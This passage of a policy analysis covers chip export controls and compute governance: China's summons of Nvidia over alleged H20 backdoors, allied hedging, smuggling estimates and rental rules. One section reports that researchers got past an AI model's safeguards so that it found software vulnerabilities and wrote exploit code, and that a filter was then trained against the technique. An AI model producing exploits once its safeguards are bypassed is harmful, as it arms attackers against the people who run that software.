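Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The regulator asserted that serious security problems had come to light in Nvidia's chips. It noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were "already mature". It required Nvidia to explain the "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and hand over supporting documents.

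In its statement, the regulator said that the technology existed and asked Nvidia about the risk, but it did not quite say that the H20 contained a shutdown switch. Some news reports made the accusation firmer. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), for example, reported that the regulator had asserted that both technologies were built into the chip. The official news agency's report in China Daily, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), was more careful, saying only that Nvidia's chips "have been alleged" to pose serious risks.

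The regulator published no test results, named no expert and described no mechanism. Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune), but it also released nothing that an outsider could check.

The claim about tracking proved roughly right, because less than five months later Nvidia announced software that locates its GPUs. Nothing comparable has emerged about remote shutdown. The closest public match for the regulator's "experts" is the American think-tank researchers who worked on operating licences, which were only a proposal.

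A summons is a mild legal step in China, not a penalty, and Geopolitechs puts the likely fines at no more than 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. When the regulator reviewed the American memory-chip maker Micron in 2023, it failed the company after just over seven weeks, and operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying Micron's products. The regulator does not appear to have published any such finding about the H20.

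In August 2025, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government work, according to press reports. In September they told large internet companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. By November they had reportedly told state-funded data centres to remove foreign AI chips if construction was less than 30% complete.

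### What Chinese companies tried to buy

The pressure worked at first. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, before Washington blocked the chip. In the quarter to October, when sales were legal again, it sold about $50 million. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said large orders had not come because of geopolitics and growing Chinese competition.

The H200 is a more revealing case because it is a much better chip and the US government wanted to sell it. The January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case licences, and the United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to speed up the approvals. But according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments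 remain minimal* (Li, 2026), deliveries were still negligible by mid-July.

By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. That month officials told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should preferably run them on Chinese chips. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up on self-sufficiency. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

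By early November, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong without Chinese import approval, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November Kress said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason.

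These figures are hard to reconcile. At about $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 H200s, and 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales to China, other sellers supplied them, or the sources' number is too high.

Chinese companies still wanted the chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) on China's unofficial market, roughly three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker Nvidia product that meets American export limits. The orders were worth over $35 billion at list price. The cards might not be delivered, and Beijing could block these orders too. Still, three of China's most important AI companies were willing to spend that much on American processors fifteen months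 after their own regulator had raised the possibility of remote shutdown.

Not everyone in China, therefore, feared a shutdown equally. Companies may have doubted that a shutdown switch existed, or thought Washington was unlikely to use it before the chips were out of date. They would also keep the profit from a better AI model, while a shutdown in a future crisis would hurt the whole country.

Some analysts think Nvidia has already lost the Chinese market. James argues that the H200 arrived too late because Chinese chips had taken over. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share in China had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in four years, which would leave the other half mostly to Chinese suppliers. Huang was lobbying against export controls at the time, so the figure deserves some caution. If it is right, most of that loss came before the summons, while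 Washington was barring Nvidia from selling its best chips. The tripled server price suggests that Chinese chips had not met demand.

Chinese companies have gained less ground in chipmaking tools. They are strong in machines that etch silicon or deposit thin layers on it, but James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts their lithography output at about five machines a year, against ASML's 130. 박 reports a Bank of America estimate that even China's target of 20 machines in 2027 would cost ASML only 2.4% of its sales.

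### Security fear, industrial policy or bargaining

The regulator may have meant what it said. American lawmakers were discussing chips that would not start without permission, and the Ministry of State Security had issued its warning before the summons. The rule for state-funded data centres also fits a real fear, since a shutdown or a leak there would hurt the government most. The advice to use American chips for training and Chinese chips for running models fits the same fear, because disabling chips during training would delay a new model, while disabling the chips that run a bank's or hospital's model would stop the service.

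The location rule for H200s does not fit this reading well. A shutdown signal would reach a chip in Malaysia at least as easily as one in Shanghai, so a government worried about shutdown would gain nothing by keeping the chips abroad. Keeping them abroad would make more sense if it feared spying on Chinese networks or wanted to reserve the home market for Huawei. Chinese commentary was also more tentative than the headlines. Pan Helin, an adviser to the industry ministry quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025), spoke of the damage to Nvidia "if" its chips had backdoors.

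Industrial policy explains more of China's response than fear of a shutdown switch does. Beijing restricted the H200 "as it seeks to reduce its dependence on US technology", AsiaOne writes. In August 2025, an account linked to the state broadcaster complained that the H20 was not advanced, environmentally friendly or safe. The first two complaints have nothing to do with a switch. Just before the summons, two members of President Trump's cabinet had publicly called the H20 a fourth-rate chip and suggested that selling it would hold back Huawei, Geopolitechs notes. Those remarks gave a government trying to build up Huawei reason to refuse the chip even if it had no concerns about a backdoor.

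However, industrial policy and fear overlap, because one reason to support Huawei is fear that the United States will again refuse to sell chips to China. That fear is older and better documented than the fear of remote disablement.

The summons may also have been a bargaining move. McGuire believes China's refusal of the H20 was one. The timing fits, because the two governments were in trade talks and Washington offered the stronger H200 about four months later. But if Beijing had been holding out for a better chip, it would presumably have accepted the H200 in bulk, and it had let in only a few tens of thousands by November 2026. It could have been waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, though Congress was by then moving to ban their sale to China.

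On balance, industrial policy is the best explanation for most of what Beijing did, because it explains both the chip funds and the H20 and H200 limits. Security fears probably influenced the rules for government users, and bargaining may have decided when the regulator acted. Nobody outside the Chinese government can say how many officials believed the switch existed.

### Hedging before and after talk of remote shutdown

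Almost all of China's measurable hedging began before Congress considered disabling chips. China had committed 687 billion yuan to its three national chip funds by May 2024. Half of that was committed before American researchers proposed operating licences for AI chips, and the plan for the other half was already public by then. Huawei built its stockpile in 2019 and 2020, and China's purchases of foreign chipmaking tools peaked in 2024.

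Some hedging has accelerated since the summons. Chinese makers of chip equipment had record orders running into 2027 (Li, 2026, *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*). Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were making chipmakers buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from Chinese suppliers. Critics of shutdown powers would expect this pattern, but Li attributes the orders to investment in memory, processors and packaging for AI, which is booming everywhere. Chinese factories also had a more direct reason than shutdown powers to buy local tools, because Congress was considering new limits on foreign tools and their servicing.

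Talk of remote disablement may have mattered more for the kind of hedge China chose. Chinese companies stockpiled American chips in early 2025, but after July officials turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell. Officials may have feared remote disablement, which would make a stockpile useless, but a wish to protect Huawei's sales would explain the change equally well.

The Micron case suggests that Beijing did not need the shutdown argument to restrict American chips. In May 2023 the same regulator barred important customers from buying Micron's memory chips, which were legal to sell, citing security problems that it never described in public. Nobody was then accusing Micron of being able to switch its chips off. China's treatment of Nvidia also softened without any public answer to the allegation. Nvidia's licensed sales in China rose from $50 million in the quarter ending in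 October 2025 to $2.4 billion a year later, although the chips came from the same company under the same government, and Congress was closer to requiring Nvidia to track them.

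## How allies and other importers have responded

China would probably try to replace American chips whatever Washington did. Hedging by France, India or Malaysia should be easier to avoid, because the United States is not trying to hold these countries back and most of them would rather keep buying American chips. The clearest test of how such countries react came in June 2026, when an American order cut off access to two AI models that customers around the world had just begun to use.

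### Nineteen days without two Anthropic models

The American company Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either one. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Fortune (2026). It took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its less powerful models kept working.

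Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government cited national security but did not publish the order. Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that older and weaker models could do the same, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. It trained a new filter that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

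Access to Mythos 5 returned less evenly. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use the model again, but four days later Anthropic was still discussing access for its other partners, including foreign ones. Allied organisations that wanted the model to find holes in their own software had to wait longer than those American organisations.

The European Commission responded mildly at first. Its spokesperson said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). In the same statement, the spokesperson called the episode a further illustration of why Europe needs more technological sovereignty (The Star, 2026, *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*). On 24 June, Roberto Viola, the Commission's most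 senior digital official, warned that American limits could harden Europe's position by feeding fears that outsiders can switch critical technology on and off (Dinzeo, 2026, *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*).

*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

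### What Europe had already planned

Nine days before the order, the European Commission had proposed a package of laws and investment targets for chips, data centres, cloud services and open-source software. The Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the computing part of the package, warned that "unilateral decisions by third-country actors" could disrupt services in Europe. European companies' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered, while three foreign companies hold more than 70%.

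The act would grade cloud services by how well they are protected from foreign control, and each member state would have to decide which public services need which grade. According to Agence Europe, one condition for a foreign provider to qualify at level 3, the second-highest grade, is that its home government must not be able to use control over the provider to interrupt the service. After 12 June it is hard to see how an American company could meet that condition.

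However, the two highest grades would cover little of the market. ICLE, an American research centre critical of the act, reports that the Commission estimates only about 10% of public-sector uses need them, though ICLE expects that share to grow. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the whole package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington. The act was still a proposal in mid-November, when European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) noted that critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

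The package's funding is also less certain than it looks. Nolan puts the investment target at €422 billion over ten years. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) breaks down the same total, including €200 billion for data centres and €120 billion for semiconductors, and explains that the figures are mostly sums the Commission hopes to attract, largely from others.

On 30 July the EU invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories" (very large data centres). Three would have at least 100,000 advanced chips each and four at least 75,000, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The announced cost is €30 billion, but the EU has committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. The organisers extended the deadline in November, and EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial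 Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now lists a final date of 4 February 2027. No chips have therefore been installed or ordered under the programme.

If the EU builds all seven sites, it will need at least 600,000 chips. They would cost $15 billion at $25,000 each, the price Burga assumed for an older Nvidia chip, and most of that money would go to the United States. Stan (2026) writes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips "will still come from America", and the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm so that bidders can get them. Europe would own the buildings and decide who uses them, which would protect it against losing a foreign cloud service but leave it as exposed as before to a supplier refusing to sell it chips.

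These plans predate the June order, so it can't have caused them. Mario Draghi recommended a cloud and AI act in a 2024 report on European competitiveness, and the Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025. Since the order, the clearest change has been in what politicians say. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports a push in November to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers, but no large new European spending commitment can be traced to the cut-off. In late June, with Fable 5 still switched off, the EU even joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for AI supply chains. Six months is a short time in European politics, though, and some of the earlier plans were partly a response to American behaviour.

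### Coercion or panic

In *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, Reiners (2026) argues that Europe's fears were overblown. In Reiners's account, officials in Washington reacted hastily to a reported flaw and used export controls because they had no other tool. If the White House wanted to coerce allies, Reiners argues, it could do so without ordering its most profitable companies to stop serving their customers. The details mostly support this account. Americans also lost access to the models, and the order covered only two models and lasted less than three weeks.

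A hospital that lost Fable 5 was cut off regardless of Washington's motive. In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, describes the episode as the moment the "kill switch" became real and says it would be unwise to play it down. The council also sees the order as part of an American strategy to contain China, which fits badly with Anthropic's account that research by another American company triggered it. The council is more convincing on practical matters, such as its point that moving data and computers to French soil would not stop the United States from switching off an American service that runs on them.

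An accidental cut-off is in one respect worse for an importer than a deliberate one, because good relations with Washington can lower the risk of coercion but did not protect Britain from an order about somebody else's security research. The order was not a complete exception. DW reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and Reiners says controls on leading models have tightened since June. The EU asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models and did not get it.

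Reiners accepts much of what critics of shutdown powers say about how importers behave. The article warns that even an exaggerated fear of a shutdown could stop the United States from becoming the global AI supplier it hopes to be.

### The court that lost an email account

Europeans were already worried because of a smaller case. In February 2025 President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. That May, the press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that ended with the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both sides agree that Khan lost the account but disagree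 about who closed it, and nobody has shown that the court as a whole was ever cut off.

Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a package from a company owned by the German state. According to the French council, one of the court's judges, Nicolas Guillou, has also lost access to American digital services since he was sanctioned in 2025. The court had particularly strong reasons to leave Microsoft because the US government was openly hostile to it. It also had an adequate substitute, since office software is much easier to replace than a leading AI model.

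An importer can also lose an American service because of a European decision. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara sued, and Microsoft restored the service within about two weeks.

### The country tiers of January 2025

The AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, divided the world into three groups, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview with chip-policy analysts. The United States and 18 friendly countries could buy chips freely, while China and other adversaries could buy none. Most other countries were each capped at roughly 50,000 H100-class chips, with exceptions for small orders and specially approved companies.

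Approved companies had to account for their chips twice a year, accept possible American inspections and meet security standards. A company from a top-tier country needed only one approval to build data centres throughout the middle tier, while a middle-tier company such as G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates, needed a separate approval for each country. The rule therefore gave many importers a reason to rent computing power from Microsoft or Amazon instead of buying their own chips. Renting would have made them more vulnerable to a withdrawal of service.

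The tiers divided the EU, with ten member states in the top tier and seventeen, including Poland, below it. The Commission protested the same day, saying the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the same after the Anthropic order 17 months later (Newman (2026), in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). Poland's government also complained, but some of the loudest objections came from American companies that stood to lose sales.

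The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. Governments had spent the preceding four months lobbying to move up a tier, and there is no sign that any of them switched to Chinese chips. The lack of switching is weak evidence against the critics, because the caps never stopped a shipment and four months is too short to change suppliers. The rule may have had a slower effect. Reiners thinks chip controls under both administrations have increased European support for depending less on the United States.

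### What importers have actually bought

Ministers' statements are a poor guide to purchases, so the table separates chips in use from chips approved, planned or announced. Figures for countries outside the EU run to late 2025.

| Importer | American chips | Huawei chips | Home-grown projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In use: about 24,000 Nvidia chips in one German supercomputer. Planned: at least 600,000 for gigafactories | No known large project | Processor designs and Mistral's models |
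| UAE and Saudi Arabia | In use: Microsoft's chips in the UAE. Approved: up to 35,000 for each country's main AI company | Offers, but no known large order | Arabic-language models |
| India | Available to rent: about 38,000 AI processors, mostly Nvidia's | No known large project | National language models, and plans for an Indian chip |
| Malaysia | In use: large data centres, many with foreign tenants | Announced: 3,000, then retracted | Chip designs licensed from Arm |

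The Gulf states have moved towards American suppliers. G42 agreed to remove its Huawei equipment under American pressure, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. A year later the American and UAE governments announced a partnership that would reportedly let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. In November 2025 Washington approved up to 35,000 for G42, 7% of that figure, and the same number for Humain, a Saudi state company that has promised not to buy from Huawei. Microsoft also has its own chips in the UAE, and said the same month that its data centres there already held the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s.

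India's government pays part of the cost when researchers and start-ups rent AI chips from private companies. Almost all these chips are American designs. Sarvam, a start-up the government chose to build a national language model, trains it on Nvidia hardware, so even India's effort at independence relies on an American supplier. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026.

Malaysia came closest to publicly choosing Huawei. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, but her office withdrew the remark a day later. The United States had warned the week before that using those chips anywhere could break its export rules. If that warning explains the retreat, American pressure stopped a small hedge before it started. In March, Malaysia had also agreed to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and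 training, a hedge that provoked no similar American reaction.

The size of Malaysia's data centres is weak evidence of what its government wants. Dylan Patel, one of the analysts in the ChinaTalk interview, estimated that the country had been adding about three gigawatts of capacity within a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide in early 2024. Much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies, which were getting around the American controls they faced. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power threatens that business.

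Defenders of export controls predicted roughly this pattern. But it is weak evidence about importers' loyalty to Nvidia, because in 2025 Huawei was reportedly offering buyers in the Gulf and Thailand only a few thousand chips.

### Other reasons to choose a non-American product

AI models are a better test of importers' preferences than chips, because importers have a choice of models. Chinese companies publish many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has downloaded, so Reiners expects these models to appeal to Europeans who worry about sovereignty.

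Chinese open-weight models also appeal to companies that don't fear a cut-off. The Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on 20 November 2026 that American companies, among them Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well, according to The Record. Airbnb has no reason to fear an American export ban on foreigners. If European companies choose the same models about as often as American ones do, fear of a cut-off explains very little of their choice. Singapore's national AI programme also based a new model on Alibaba's Qwen in late 2025, months before the Anthropic order, and Qwen's ability in Southeast Asian languages is enough to explain that decision.

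Buying a worse or more expensive product for the sake of control is stronger evidence of hedging. Customers of the French company Mistral may be doing this. The Next Web reports that after the cut-off, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, thanked Anthropic and the US government for showing why Mistral was in an interesting position, but admitted that "we do not yet own the best language models". Figures on how many customers switched to Mistral because of the order would be more useful than this publicity, but none have appeared.

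Europe's sovereignty measures have several motives too. The Commission wants to keep European data away from foreign authorities and to build up European companies. Nolan also cites tariffs and Trump's demand for Greenland as reasons Europeans have come to distrust the United States. An American promise never to disable a chip would not remove any of these motives.

Fear of losing access is still one of the motives, and official documents name it. At a workshop on 3 July 2026, two days after Fable 5 returned, a Commission official told chip companies that the EU depends on foreign suppliers for nearly 100% of its AI hardware. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026) lists the resulting dangers as export controls, supply disruptions, prices set by the supplier and the difficulty of switching. It does not list remote disablement. Europe is hedging against the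 refusal of new chips and the withdrawal of services, both of which have happened before. If American chips came with operating licences, the planned gigafactories would be exposed to remote disablement as well.

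## How much hedging weakens compute governance

Europe, India and the Gulf states hedge mostly with American chips, so Washington has lost little control so far. Hedging weakens compute governance only when it takes away something the governing state needs. The state needs to know where the chips are and who uses them, and it needs to be able to set conditions, usually by controlling the buyer's next order. It also wants its own companies to stay ahead in compute, so that the most capable AI systems appear first where it can regulate them. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, links this lead to the ability to set conditions, arguing that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have great influence over the rules for using it.

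The January 2026 US rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, sets such conditions. It caps shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold to US customers and requires buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips. But only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, according to Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). Beijing has kept most of the chips out, and the conditions bind only buyers who take them.

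### What each hedge costs the governing state

The ratings below are rough judgements. Renting chips abroad is one of the main ways Chinese companies get around a refusal to supply them, though it is not strictly a hedge.

| Response | Knowledge of chips and users | Power to set conditions | Lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second American supplier | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Supplier in a friendly country | Small loss if governments share records | Shared with another government | Small loss |
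| Stockpile of American chips | Small loss | Weaker until the chips are out of date | Small, temporary loss |
| American chips rented abroad | Location known, users often unknown | Weak before November 2026, stronger since | Loss if the tenant is a rival |
| Smuggled American chips | Large loss | Large loss | Large loss if they reach a rival |
| Chips made outside American control | Large loss | Nearly total loss | Depends on how many the maker can produce |

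A stockpile matters less each year because other buyers keep adding computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continues, a stockpile equal to 10% of one quarter's worldwide sales will equal about 0.6% of a quarter's sales three years later. An importer that wants to keep up will have to order again, and the supplier's government can then set new conditions.

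### Smuggling as evasion

The timing of smuggling suggests that most of it simply evades a ban already in force. In late 2023 CNAS thought the volumes were fairly low. Volumes grew after Washington tightened its controls that October, and the ban on H20 sales in April 2025 gave smugglers more business.

The loss of control to smugglers therefore results from refusing supply, and we can infer little from it about what remote disablement would add. A smuggling network can still become a hedge later, because the brokers and shell companies that evaded one ban can help a buyer evade the next.

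### Estimates of smuggled chips

The earlier estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. Epoch estimated the flow of smuggled chips from both ends.

At the export end, Epoch added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, made up nearly 90% of that total. Epoch then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of diverted compute, with a middle value of 25%. The resulting estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

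At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers (20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each might handle in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), which gave about 700,000 chips. Epoch combined the two estimates to produce the final one, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and estimated from these and other sources that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk built on that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch used parts of the CNAS method for the Chinese side of its estimate.

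Customs records are a better check because they don't depend on what journalists found. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 100,000 chips at the average price in the Super Micro case, about $31,000 a chip. Some of the servers may have held no AI chips, but the estimate also excludes chips smuggled by other routes.

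The highest recent figure comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman also note that servers passing through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis sells its full data to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. It may also include much of 2026, which Epoch's does not.

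### Megaspeed and rented compute

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how smuggling and legal renting can overlap. In October 2023 the Commerce Department blocked sales of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. According to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a newly registered Singaporean owner took over Megaspeed three weeks later, and Nvidia certified it as a cloud partner four days after that. Megaspeed ended that year with $5.7 million in cash, but Alibaba had signed up as its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars to buy chips. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was nominally Singaporean.

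By November 2025 Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, but didn't say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If that is true, Epoch's list of known cases shrinks by about 40%.

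Even then, the United States would have lost some control. Grunewald explains that renting chips to Alibaba from Southeast Asia was generally legal, so American officials could have known where every chip was without having any say over how Alibaba used it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses compute unless something like a "Know Your Customer" rule makes providers identify their customers.

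Rented compute is harder to estimate than smuggled chips. Grunewald thinks the two together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Epoch's figures imply that China also had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. If smuggled and rented chips make up 45 to 50% of the total, and smugglers supplied 660,000, Chinese companies were renting roughly 300,000 to 550,000. This estimate is rough because the two sources are several months apart and may use different counting methods.

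### The rule of November 2026

Renting chips long escaped American export controls because the Commerce Department advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In August 2026, a US agency began mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after a new Chinese model, Kimi K3, drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

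The rule took effect on 19 November and applies to any seller that knows its chips will go to a data centre above the 12-million-point limit for Chinese customers. That limit is low, equivalent to about 760 H100s. A chip's score is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, which gives an H100 about 15,800 points. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer across connected sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

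Washington enforces the limit through its power over future sales. Data centres that already exceed the limit must get a licence by the February deadline or "face future export restrictions". That threat should work on an operator that wants more Nvidia chips, but it would be much weaker against one that could expand with Huawei chips. Hedging by a data centre in Malaysia could therefore reduce American control over a company in China.

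The rule leaves gaps. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, and McGuire adds that sellers need no licence to supply Chinese companies' American subsidiaries. Nanos and colleagues also believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source of the restricted chips reaching China. If they are right, the Chip Security Act would not cover the start of the main route to China, because it exempts chips inside the United States.

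Tighter enforcement also hurts importers that Washington wants to keep as customers. About half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled by mid-November, just before the rule came out, according to bankers cited in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers in Southeast Asia that they can't deliver servers already on order.

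These customers' governments help enforce American controls. Malaysia has required permits for shipping American AI chips since 2025, and in October 2026 it announced it had stopped a $12.2 million shipment of AI servers falsely labelled as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). One seizure is tiny compared with the gap in the customs records. But American inspectors can't search Malaysian ports on their own authority, so losing Malaysia's cooperation could harm Washington more than losing the country's chip orders.

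### Forecasts of Chinese chip output

Chips made in China are not subject to any American conditions, so how much they weaken compute governance depends mainly on how many there are. In December 2025, McGuire forecast Huawei's output by combining public estimates of its capacity with the performance figures in its product plans. The high forecast is twice the median.

| Year | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, high case | Computing power in the high case, as a share of Nvidia's output |
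|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | About 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | About 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | About 2% |

McGuire expects Huawei's share to fall even though its output grows, because Nvidia would make more chips each year and improve its chips faster. In the median case, Huawei's share falls from under 3% to 1%.

Even the starting figures for Chinese chip output are uncertain. The Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside the chips) but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. If memory is the main obstacle, output could jump once Chinese companies learn to make enough of it. McGuire, who wants to keep the controls, forecasts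 only to 2027, but a new chip industry would take longer than that to weaken American control the most.

### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, looks further ahead. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In its looser scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the big American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the US government stops smuggling and unapproved renting and withdraws the H200 licences. The table restates Rhodium's ratios as China's compute as a percentage of America's.

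| Policy | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese production lags | US lead in 2030 if Chinese production scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 times | 5 times (China at 20%) | 3 times (China at 33%) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times (China at 6%) | 5 times (China at 20%) |

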